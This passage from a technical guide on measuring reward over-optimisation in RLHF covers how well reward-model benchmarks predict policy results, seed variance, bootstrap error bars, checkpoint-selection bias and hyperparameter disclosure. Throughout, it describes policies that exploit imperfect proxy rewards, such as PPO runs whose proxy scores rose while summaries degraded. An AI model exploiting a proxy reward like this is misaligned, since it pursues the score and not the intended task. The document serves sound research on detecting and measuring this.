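| Which is best if the developer can stop at the peak? | Best gold score | Location of the peak, and how often the experimenter measured gold reward |
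| What does training for a fixed time produce? | Final gold score | Final KL, and the best score |
| When should training stop? | Peak location | The range within 5% of the peak |
| How much do proxy scores overstate progress? | Proxy–gold gap | How the experimenter matched the scales, and whether gold reward was rising or falling |
| How much does the imperfect proxy cost? | NDR | Both gold gains, and the KL of both runs |
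| How do many reward models rank over a whole sweep? | Average gold reward, or γ | The upper limit in d, and the ranking at a second limit |

Whichever summary score a report puts first, it can add a line giving the gold reward and KL at the start, peak and end. For A, this line would read "0 at the start, 1.00 at 4 nats, 0.75 at 9 nats". The line requires no extra measurements and shows the best score, the final score, the decline and the stopping point.

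If the best-of-n formula fits well, the two coefficients and the fitted range give a reader still more information. From "α = 1.00, β = 0.25, fitted from d = 0.5 to 3", a reader can calculate the gold reward at any KL in that range and the average over any part of it. The gap, the NDR and γ still can't be calculated without the second curve, so a report that uses them should publish that curve's points too.

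## Reward-model benchmark scores as predictors of policy results

Benchmark accuracy can be measured without an optimisation experiment, unlike all the summary scores in the previous section. The experimenter scores a fixed set of responses with the reward model and counts how often the better response gets the higher score. If benchmark accuracy reliably predicted the quality of the resulting policy, most over-optimisation experiments would be unnecessary.

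RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, consists of pairs of responses, so random scoring gets 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder successor with 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model must score the good one highest, so random scoring gets 25%. Evaluating an 8B reward model takes about eight minutes. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the benchmark's name.

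### When accuracy determines the result

In the simple case described earlier, where the proxy is the gold reward plus independent normal noise, accuracy fixes the outcome of best-of-n completely. If the test pairs are random draws from the same responses and ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold, the integral for accuracy in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* simplifies to:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

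Best-of-n with this proxy achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from selecting on the gold reward itself, whatever the value of n.

| Accuracy | 60% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the possible gold gain | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The errors that make the gold reward fall are often rare, and rare errors barely affect accuracy. Suppose a proxy ranks 1,000 equally likely responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. Its accuracy on random pairs is 99.8%. Best-of-16 sampling picks the worst response 1.6% of the time, but best-of-1,000 picks it 63% of the time.

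The paper's best-of-n curves show that policy results can differ greatly even when accuracies are similar. The gold reward hardly declined under any proxy with one gold model, but it declined under nearly all of them with another.

### How closely accuracy tracks results

To measure the link, the same paper trained ten reward models on one set of comparisons, each with a different share of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold model for the other nine, giving 90 ordered pairs. Accuracy was the proxy's agreement with the gold model on RewardBench responses, and the outcome was the normalised drop ratio. The table gives two rank correlations, which both range from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings).

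| Optimiser | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.61 | 0.47 |

The Kendall figures mean that ranking by accuracy orders about 83% of pairs correctly for best-of-n and 73% for PPO, compared with 50% for guessing.

These correlations are less certain than they would be with 90 independent data points, because the 90 pairs are formed from only ten models. Each model appears in 18 pairs. Two models also agree equally often whichever one is gold, so there are only 45 separate accuracy values. Treating the pairs as independent would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.73 for the PPO result, while ten independent observations would give an interval from about zero to 0.90. The real uncertainty probably lies between the two, and recomputing the correlation with each model left out in turn would estimate it better.

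The paper's PPO figure of 0.61 also differs from one in an appendix that varies the KL penalty. With no penalty, the appendix gives a Spearman correlation of 0.48 for the same reward models and doesn't explain the difference. The correlation rises to 0.67 at a penalty coefficient of 0.05, and the appendix suggests that the penalty makes PPO more stable and therefore more predictable. But the unexplained difference is two-thirds as large as that rise, so the effect of the penalty is unclear.

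Malik and colleagues have much more data for best-of-n. They drew 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model with supervised training but no RLHF, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. Across the reward models, the average result on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

Two choices helped raise that correlation. The reward models covered a wide range of scores, which makes any real relationship easier to see. Malik and colleagues also deliberately chose a weak policy. When they tried stronger ones, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. Accuracy is therefore likely to be less predictive of the result for a developer with a strong policy and easy questions.

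The correlation also depends on the subject of the test prompts. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, best-of-n results on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with reward-model accuracy on mathematics prompts, but at only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts. Under PPO, mathematics results correlated at 0.15 with accuracy on mathematics prompts.

### Where the link breaks down under PPO

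Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from the same Tulu policy. That policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before PPO. The table groups the reward models by how well they match the policy. "Same lineage" means the reward model started from a Tulu 3 model, and "matching prompts" means its training data included the preference set that supplied the PPO prompts.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
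|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but poor scores | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

(The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

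The benchmark identifies the worst reward models. But among the nine in the first row, a gap of almost 19 points in benchmark score made no visible difference to the policy. Each PPO figure comes from the best checkpoint, so it would not reflect a decline later in training.

A single correlation over all 17 runs would be misleading. It is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without the reward model that scored 6.1, which was deliberately bad. Without all three poor models it is −0.72, because the reward models with the highest scores gave some of the worst policies. A report that gives such a correlation should include the scatter plot, so that readers can see whether the result depends on a few very bad reward models that nobody would use.

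### The effect of model lineage

Here are two of the 17 reward models, one trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and one from Tulu 3 8B SFT:

| | Llama-based | Tulu-based |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 72.6 | 49.8 |
| RewardBench | 88.9 | 77.0 |
| Best-of-16 | 56.4 | 48.0 |
| After PPO | 54.5 | 60.2 |

The Llama-based reward model did much better than the Tulu-based one on both benchmarks and under best-of-16. Under PPO, however, it improved the policy by 0.4 points, compared with 6.1 for the Tulu-based model.

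These two reward models also differ in their training data and settings, but a comparison of more similar models gives the same result. The Llama-based model in the table, a second Llama-based one and a different Tulu-based one were all trained on the same preference data, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The policy trained with this Tulu-based model scored 60.4, and those trained with the two Llama-based models scored 54.5 and 55.8. The difference remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker KL penalty.

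Lineage here means something narrower than model family. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a tokeniser and come from the same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. They differ only in their later training, but that was enough to lower results by several points.

Best-of-n may avoid the problem because it only selects from responses sampled from the initial policy. PPO moves the policy towards new responses, where a mismatched reward model may be less reliable. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model or its relatives, but they didn't test whether this bias explains the PPO results.

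The runs also don't prove that the mismatch itself caused the poor results. Every run used a Tulu policy, so reward models based on Llama Instruct might work badly with PPO whatever the policy. Training a Llama Instruct policy against both kinds of reward model would distinguish between these explanations.

Some evidence from another model family is consistent with this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, replaced the reward model of a partly trained Qwen policy with a better one. A Qwen-based replacement trained on 20,000 comparisons raised the gold reward more than a Llama-based one trained on the same number. The Llama-based replacement still helped, so a difference in lineage doesn't always eliminate the gain.

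The use of a shared starting model also limits how far the earlier correlations apply. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, all ten reward models and the policy started from the same Llama model, which favours a high correlation. A developer who picks a reward model from a public leaderboard, where starting models vary, may see a weaker correlation than the paper's 0.61 for PPO.

### Which test comparisons predict best

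Accuracy depends on which responses the benchmark compares. Kim and colleagues tested 14 reward models on 16 versions of a mathematics benchmark and checked how well each version predicted γ, the area-based score for over-optimisation. They report r², the square of the correlation. These are seven of the versions, with a trained reward model as gold and a policy called MetaMATH:

| Correct responses | Incorrect responses | r² with γ |
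|---|---|---|
| 1 written by a person | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.015 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.145 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a randomly chosen model | 0.720 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 style variants from GPT-4o | 0.143 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from randomly chosen models | 0.838 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from randomly chosen models | 0.870 |
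| 3 from randomly chosen models | 3 from randomly chosen models | 0.877 |

RewardBench uses the design in the first row for mathematics, and scores from that design barely predict policy results. The human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model can separate many pairs by length without checking the mathematics. Incorrect responses from several models give much better predictions than restyled versions of one response, probably because they contain a wider range of mistakes.

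The version that best predicted γ was not the best predictor of PPO results. One version had an r² above 0.83 with PPO results, while another had an r² close to 0.9 with γ but only 0.74 with PPO results. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, with γ as the target.

A simpler explanation is that γ comes from best-of-n curves, so a benchmark chosen to match γ is a benchmark for best-of-n. The versions closest to γ give credit only when every correct response outscores every incorrect one, much as best-of-n depends on the single top response. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a steady training signal than on strict ranking. The evidence for either explanation is limited because the PPO experiments covered only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other.

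*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* found that the most predictive test pairs depended on the optimiser. Accuracy on pairs of middling and poor responses best predicted best-of-n results, while accuracy on pairs of good and middling responses was a better predictor for PPO. The paper's explanation is that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model's ability to rank good responses matters more. Collecting five responses per prompt instead of two raised the Spearman correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

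Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has one part based on human preferences and another on correct answers. According to the summary by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of RLHF results. The PPO runs by Malik and colleagues give this limited support. Across the 14 reward models that were not deliberately poor, the Spearman correlation with PPO results was −0.22 for the human-preference part, −0.61 for the correctness part and −0.78 for RewardBench. The human-preference correlation was the least negative, but higher scores on all three tended to go with worse PPO results.

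*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognise what suits a particular user, and concludes that its benchmark "strongly correlates" with policy results. But the Spearman correlations, over six reward models, are 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ranking six models at random would give a correlation of 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time.

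The reported confidence intervals are narrow, but they are for each reward model's accuracy, which is measured on roughly a thousand comparisons per domain. More comparisons would make each accuracy figure more precise, but testing whether accuracy predicts policy results requires more reward models.

### Using the policy's own responses

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Malik and colleagues cite *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025), which found that RLHF results are affected by both accuracy and the variance of the scores given to a policy's responses to the same prompt.

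Suppose one reward model gives four responses scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The two models have the same accuracy, and best-of-n makes the same choices with both. In reinforcement learning without rescaling, the first gives a training signal ten times as strong.

Wang and colleagues use this information to predict what will happen when a developer changes the reward model partway through training. The method has four steps:

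1. Sample about 16 responses per prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with the old and new reward models, and take the difference, Δr.
3. For each prompt, calculate the covariance between Δr and the quantity of interest, such as length or gold reward.
4. Average the covariances over the prompts. A positive average predicts that the quantity will rise.

Suppose the four responses have gold scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new reward model lowers the first two responses' scores by 0.5 and raises the last two by 0.5. The covariance between the gold scores and these changes is 0.5, so the forecast is a higher gold reward than under the old model. If the new model instead adds 0.5 to every score, the covariance is zero and the forecast is no change.

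They tested the method by training each of six Qwen policies further with each of nine reward models, eight altered and one unaltered as a control, for 54 runs in all. They fixed the forecasts before the runs began. In two of the altered set-ups the responses became extremely long, so the main analysis covers the other six.

The forecasts were very good early in training. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted ranking of the six changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the observed change in the proxy–gold gap and 0.89 with the change in gold reward. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for the gap had fallen to −0.77. The pattern was the same with a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, where the correlation was 0.89 early and −0.83 late.

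A short pilot run would have been just as misleading, because the ranking observed at step 25 had also reversed by step 200. By then, the method still correctly predicted the policy's formatting and length, but it no longer predicted the gap.

Three realistic replacement reward models, all trained on more data than the original, kept their predicted order to the end. That is encouraging, but three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six, and the policy was small, at 1.7B parameters. For now, the method is useful for seeing which behaviours a new reward model will encourage first, but it is a poor substitute for a full-length run.

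### What an accuracy figure can support

For best-of-n, accuracy is good enough to shortlist reward models if the benchmark covers the same kind of task and n is moderate. The strongest evidence is for n = 16. Accuracy can't determine the order of reward models with similar scores, and it is weaker evidence at large n, where rare errors matter most.

Running best-of-n directly often takes little more compute than running a benchmark. RewardBench 2 requires each reward model to score more than 7,000 responses, while best-of-16 on 500 questions with checkable answers requires it to score 8,000. The experimenter can reuse the same 8,000 responses for every reward model. The direct experiment is the better choice when answers can be checked for correctness.

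For PPO, benchmark scores are useful for rejecting reward models that score very low, but not for choosing among the rest. In the runs by Malik and colleagues, the cut-off was between 41 and 50 on RewardBench 2, though it may differ for other policies. Above it, lineage and training prompts mattered more than the score. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model. A developer can apply that recipe to a model from the policy's own lineage, with prompts like those in the PPO run, and then compare the remaining candidates in full PPO runs.

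With either optimiser, benchmark accuracy does not show where gold reward peaks or how far it falls afterwards, so a developer choosing n, a KL budget or a stopping point still needs the gold-reward curve.

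## Seeds, checkpoint choice and error bars

Two runs of an over-optimisation experiment with identical data and settings can give different curves. Part of the difference comes from random choices during training, which the seed fixes for each run. The rest comes from scoring a limited number of prompts and responses. An error bar covers only the factors that the experimenter allowed to vary, so a report has to name them.

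| Source | What differs between repetitions | How to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model pretraining | Starting weights and the sample of pretraining text | Build reward models on separately pretrained base models |
| Reward-model fine-tuning | Starting weights of the output layer, order of the data, and the sample of comparisons | Retrain the reward model with a new seed and new comparisons |
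| Policy training | Order of the prompts and responses sampled during training | Repeat the PPO run with a new seed |
| Test prompts | Which prompts the experimenter happened to choose | Resample the prompts when computing the error bar |
| Sampled responses | What the policy happens to write for each prompt | Draw several responses per prompt |

Best-of-n involves no policy training, so only the other four sources apply to it.

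### Reward models that agree until a policy is optimised against them

Changing a reward model's seed can change which response it scores highest, even when its accuracy on ordinary test data barely changes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. On a Reddit summarisation task, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, but they often gave their highest scores to different summaries from the same set of 16.

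| Size | Accuracy, mean ± standard deviation | Same best-of-16 choice, shared pretraining | Same best-of-16 choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| 770M | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| 3B | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Models choosing at random would agree with each other 6% of the time. Larger reward models were more accurate but did not agree more often. Even 3B models that shared their pretraining picked different summaries in 43% of cases, so the fine-tuning seed matters too.

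The disagreement also affects measured rewards. When a 3B reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.21 on average. The same summaries gained 1.96 under reward models that shared the 3B model's pretraining and 1.68 under models that did not. Optimising a policy with reinforcement learning widened the disagreement further, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

Ensembles, which average several reward models, give further evidence that the pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed. With best-of-64 summaries, the win rate over the initial policy was 85.3% for single 3B models, 87.3% for ensembles of five that differed in fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% for ensembles of five that differed in pretraining seed.

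The seed can also change which unwanted behaviour a policy learns. Eisenstein and colleagues trained dialogue policies against five reward models with different pretraining seeds. With three of the five, the share of answers written as lists rose to about half, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. The policies' own training seeds may explain part of the difference between these three and the other two.

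Few groups can afford to repeat pretraining, but they can use the 15 pretrained models that Eisenstein and colleagues released. They can also use several public base models, although these differ in architecture and data too. A group that does neither should state that its error bars apply to one base model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, for example, the seeds changed only the output layer's starting weights and the order of the data. The main PPO plot averages three policy seeds, and the others use one because the variance seemed low. The variance might have been higher across separately pretrained reward models.

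### How much repeated runs differ

Reinforcement learning researchers worried about seeds before RLHF became common. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) cites Henderson and colleagues (2018) as showing that deep reinforcement learning is sensitive to seeds, and notes that tool-calling papers still typically report a single run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) proposed ways to calculate intervals from only a few runs.

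In the best-known study of seed variation in language models, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine trained models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed used to sample responses. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure is probably the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points for independent answers to 30 questions, the size of their smallest test. In their main results, which use ten seeds per model, the standard deviations on that test are mostly 3 to 7 points.

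As a result, several published claims did not hold up. Open-RS1 scored 28.9%, compared with 28.7% for the model it was trained from, although the original Open-RS paper had reported strong gains. Most of the other models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point also showed no significant improvement, though DeepScaleR did, at 37.0%. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds on small tests. They also found differences of up to 8 points between computing clusters, so an experimenter should score all the policies in a comparison on the same hardware.

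Variation from sampling responses and prompts is the easiest to reduce, because it only takes more of both. Variation between training runs takes far more compute to measure, and rerunning the evaluation with new seeds doesn't capture it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning run with identical data, settings and test, and always used each model's most probable answer. The variance between runs was still about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report.

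*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a more serious example. It trained three policies with each of two reward objectives and measured a "dependence gap", intended to show whether a policy's behaviour depends on its stated reasoning. The gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 under the accuracy objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 under the faithfulness objective. Each run's gap was statistically significant against its own controls, so a single accuracy run could have supported a confident claim in either direction, depending on which run was reported.

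Seeds don't always matter this much. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) ran reinforcement learning on programming problems with three seeds for each of three conditions. The standard deviation was below 0.5 points for a 32B model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7B model, and the conditions ranked in the same order every time.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) ran five training procedures on three models, with three seeds each. Direct preference optimisation generally reduced the differences between seeds. The typical standard deviation of the paper's agreement score ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and procedure. An experimenter therefore can't safely reuse an error bar from another paper's set-up.

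The number of test prompts also affects the spread between seeds. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained three question-answering systems with five seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.006 to 0.010 on tests with more than 3,000 questions, but 0.022 to 0.028 on a test with 125. Even the larger figures leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions, because every run answered the same 125. At an accuracy of 40%, a sample of 125 questions gives a standard error of 0.044.

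### How to divide nine runs

Suppose the final gold reward has a variance of 0.04 between reward models and 0.01 between policy runs against the same reward model. These numbers are invented, because Eisenstein and colleagues tabulate the average gold reward from single reward models but not its spread. With R reward models and P policy runs on each, the standard error of the average gold reward is:

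√(0.04/R + 0.01/(R × P))

The experimenter can do nine policy runs. The last column shows the average error bar from treating the nine scores as independent.

| Design | Standard error for a claim about the method | Error bar if treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, nine runs | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Three reward models, three runs each | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Nine reward models, one run each | 0.07 | 0.07 |

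With one reward model, extra policy runs average out only the variance between policy runs, which is the smaller of the two variances, and the usual standard error formula gives an error bar six times too small. Spreading the runs over nine reward models is best for a claim about the method and makes the usual formula correct, but it requires training eight more reward models. With these variances, a second policy run per reward model is worthwhile only if training a reward model takes more than eight times as much compute as training a policy.

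The right standard error depends on the claim. A developer who will use one particular reward model needs only the variation between policy runs, so nine runs on that model give a valid standard error of 0.03. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) discloses well that its error bars cover only some of the variation, noting that some of its seed runs share an initialisation and that their spread therefore does not measure variation in the full pipeline.

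Comparisons between methods need fewer runs if both methods use the same reward models. Suppose an experimenter does two runs on each of nine reward models, one with a mitigation and one without. If a lenient reward model raises both scores equally, the difference between them doesn't change. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.05, compared with 0.11 if each method had its own nine reward models. In practice, the mitigation may help more with some reward models than with others, so the experimenter should calculate the difference for each reward model and base the error bar on the spread of those nine differences.

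### The nested bootstrap

The formula above works for an average. It doesn't give an error bar for the location of a peak or the area under a curve, and it leaves out the test prompts. A bootstrap handles all of these by repeatedly resampling the experiment's own data. In a nested bootstrap, the resampling follows the structure of the experiment:

1. From the R reward models, draw R at random with replacement. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
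2. For each reward model drawn, draw the same number of its policy runs with replacement.
3. Draw a set of test prompts with replacement, and use that same set for every run and checkpoint, because all of them answered the same prompts.
4. If there are several responses per prompt, draw from those with replacement too.
5. Recalculate the whole result from this artificial data set, including any curve fit, and record the number of interest, such as the KL at the peak.
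6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 a few thousand times. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recorded numbers is the 95% interval.

Resampling must keep all checkpoints from a run together, because they share that run's random variation. For best-of-n, step 2 is unnecessary, and each reward model keeps its own full curve.

A bootstrap can't make up for too few reward models. With three, step 1 has a 1 in 27 (3.7%) chance of drawing the lowest-scoring model all three times. Since that is more than 2.5%, a bootstrap of the three averages gives an interval that runs from the lowest to the highest. If the scores have a symmetric distribution, this "95%" interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* also found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow.

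*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap as the default, but suggests checking whether the data suit a more powerful method such as Student's t interval. For a simple average of roughly normal scores, the t interval is the better choice with few reward models. It extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean with three reward models, 1.2 with five and 0.8 with nine. Going from three to five halves the width, so there is good reason to treat five as a practical minimum.

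### Drawing a band when runs reach different KLs

Checkpoints saved at the same training step in different PPO runs usually have different KLs, so the experimenter can't average the runs point by point. Wolf and colleagues pool the checkpoints from all seeds, sort them into KL ranges, and plot the mean and standard deviation in each range. This is simple, but a run with three checkpoints in a range counts three times as much as a run with one.

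A safer method takes four steps:

1. Choose a grid of distances, evenly spaced in d, the square root of the KL.
2. For each run, interpolate the gold reward at each grid point between the two nearest checkpoints. Don't extend a run beyond its last checkpoint.
3. Average the runs at each grid point, and calculate the band with the nested bootstrap.
4. End the band where the first run ends. Beyond that, show the remaining runs as separate lines.

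The last step prevents a false decline in the average. Suppose four runs have gold rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2 at d = 4, and only the fourth continues to d = 5, where it still scores 0.2. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.2 although no run got worse. If a run's KL rises and then falls during training, the run can have two gold rewards at the same KL, so a band plotted against training steps is clearer.

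Averages can hide over-optimisation as well as create it. Take two runs with gold rewards of d(1 − 0.25d) and d(0.5 − 0.0625d). Both peak at 1.0, the first at d = 2 and the second at d = 4. Their average peaks at 0.9. At d = 4 the average is 0.5, which looks like a moderate decline, but the first run has lost its entire gain while the second is at its peak. Wolf and colleagues also plot each seed separately, and some of their seeds were so strongly over-optimised that later rounds of training could not recover them. Plotting individual runs as thin lines behind the band makes such cases visible.

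The caption should state what the band represents. Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds for most settings and four for one. They describe the band as a standard deviation in their description of the method, but as a standard error in the caption of one plot. With eight seeds, the standard deviation is 2.8 times the standard error. The standard deviation shows how far a new run is likely to fall from the average, and the standard error shows how precisely the experiment has estimated that average.

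### The bias in the best checkpoint

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured gold reward tends to select for lucky measurement noise as well as a good policy. Suppose the true gold reward is the same at 20 checkpoints, and each is measured on 400 responses whose gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the noise is independent across checkpoints, each measured mean has a standard error of 0.05, and the highest of the 20 overstates the true reward by 0.09 on average.

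| Readings | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess of the highest | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

This bias can make a method appear to over-optimise when it has not. The final score on the plateau is right on average, so subtracting the best score from it gives a false decline of 0.09. The bias also favours methods with more checkpoints. When the reported score is the best intermediate checkpoint over several settings, as in Malik and colleagues, the count should include the checkpoints from every setting tried.

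The remedy is to select the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its gold reward on another, with new responses. With 2,000 prompts, the experimenter might select on 1,000 and report on the other 1,000. Noise that favoured the checkpoint during selection then doesn't inflate its reported score. The experimenter can also swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two results, which recovers most of the precision lost by splitting. To measure the decline, the experimenter scores both the selected checkpoint and the final one on the reporting prompts.

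Using separate prompts to choose and score a checkpoint removes only the noise from prompts and responses. If one run produces an unusually good policy at step 300, that policy will score well on both sets of prompts, but a new run may not reproduce it. A claim about the method therefore needs the same selection rule in every run, with the results averaged over all runs. Reporting the best of several seeds introduces a larger version of the same bias. With the variances from the nine-run example, the best of five runs, each on its own reward model, is 0.26 above the true average.

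Fixing the checkpoint in advance avoids the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues trained every policy for a set number of steps and evaluated the last checkpoint.

### What a single run can support

According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), groups that can do only one run may use a single seed for a measurement whose variation is visible within the run, such as processing speed averaged over repeated batches. A two-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning needs more seeds, because the variation between seeds is larger than the gain.

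One PPO run can show that over-optimisation happened in that run. Researchers select the apparent peak on one set of prompts, then score the peak and the final checkpoint on another set. If the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 1, then 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 0.03, and a fall of 0.2 is well outside the noise. The researchers can report that this policy, trained against this reward model, got worse by that amount. That is enough evidence to refute a claim that over-optimisation never occurs in such a set-up, and enough for a developer deciding whether to release that policy.

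A run without a decline supports much less, because another seed might decline. One run also cannot locate the peak for future runs or show that a mitigation works. With the variances used above, two single runs on different reward models would have to differ by about 0.62 for the gap to be significant at the 5% level. On the same reward model, the threshold would be 0.28, but the conclusion would apply only to that reward model. The group would also need to get those variances from another source, since one run per method provides no estimate of them.

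Single runs at many settings are more informative than one isolated run. Rafailov and colleagues used one seed per configuration, but win rates rose and then fell across many separately trained models, so one unlucky seed can't explain the pattern. The ranking of two neighbouring configurations, however, rests on one run of each and could change with different seeds.

A group with a small budget can also run the experiment several times with smaller models, or use best-of-n. Fine-tuning five reward models and scoring the same pool of responses with each gives five curves and an error bar without any PPO runs, though the error bar applies only to best-of-n.

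## Hyperparameters, tuning budgets and released materials

To reproduce another group's over-optimisation curve, researchers have to match that group's settings for reward-model training, policy optimisation, generation and evaluation. Some of these settings change only how quickly the policy moves along the curve, while others change the curve itself by changing the gold reward the policy reaches at a given KL divergence.

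The method in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model at intervals during PPO. Policies that trained for longer between retrainings reached a higher gold score at the same KL, so reproducing the curves requires knowing the interval. The paper suggests that longer intervals help because PPO's value function, which predicts the reward still to come, is inaccurate just after the reward model changes.

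### A PPO reproduction in detail

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt a 2020 OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They had OpenAI's paper, data and code, but still had to guess at some steps. For example, OpenAI's paper describes a million training episodes, but the dataset has only 116,722 posts, so they inferred that OpenAI had reused them. OpenAI's paper also wrongly gives the scale of the reward model's initial output weights as 1/(d + 1), where d is the width of the model, while the code uses 1/√(d + 1). At a width of 2,048, these differ by a factor of about 45.

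The reproduction used models from the open Pythia family at three sizes, with four seeds per size. OpenAI had searched for a learning rate separately at each stage, but the reproduction used a single rate throughout. Reward-model accuracy rose from 62.8% at 1B parameters to 66.9% at 2.8B and 68.9% at 6.9B. The policies' win rates over human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-3.5, also rose with size, reaching nearly 80% for the best 6.9B policy. These results match the direction of OpenAI's but not their exact values, since the base models and learning rates differ.

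Two of the 1B runs over-optimised badly, ending at KLs of about 50 and 85 nats. Their responses could be at most 53 tokens long, so this is roughly one nat per token or more. The KL penalty of 0.05 per nat reduced their reward by about 2.5 and 4.3 points, but their total reward was still higher than in the other runs because their proxy scores had risen by even more. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the summaries ran all their words together without spaces.

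The weak proxy may be part of the explanation, because the 1B reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger ones. Huang and colleagues released the failed runs along with the successful ones, so other researchers can investigate.

### Settings to disclose at each stage

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for PPO's initial KL coefficient, so two runs reported as using "standard settings" could have coefficients that differ tenfold. This table lists the main settings to report, with the reproduction's values as an example.

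| Stage | Setting | Huang and colleagues | How it can move the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Comparisons and passes | 92,858, one pass | Fewer distinct comparisons give a weaker proxy and a lower peak |
| Reward model | Learning rate, batch size | 3×10⁻⁶, 64 | Poor training leaves a proxy that ranks responses less accurately |
| Reward model | Zero point | Human-written summaries average 0 | Changes the effect of any fixed penalty |
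| Policy | Learning rate | 3×10⁻⁶, falling linearly | Changes the KL gained per step; a very high rate can damage existing abilities |
| Policy | Batch size | 512 responses | Small batches give noisy updates, which can add KL without adding reward |
| Policy | Passes over each batch | 4 | Too many passes overfit the batch |
| Policy | Clipping parameter | 0.2 | A higher value allows larger updates and can make training unstable |
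| Policy | KL coefficient | 0.05, subtracted from the reward | Limits how far the run gets |
| Generation | Temperature | 0.7 | Changes the range of responses that the reward model scores |
| Generation | Length limit | 53 tokens | Limits both padding and KL |
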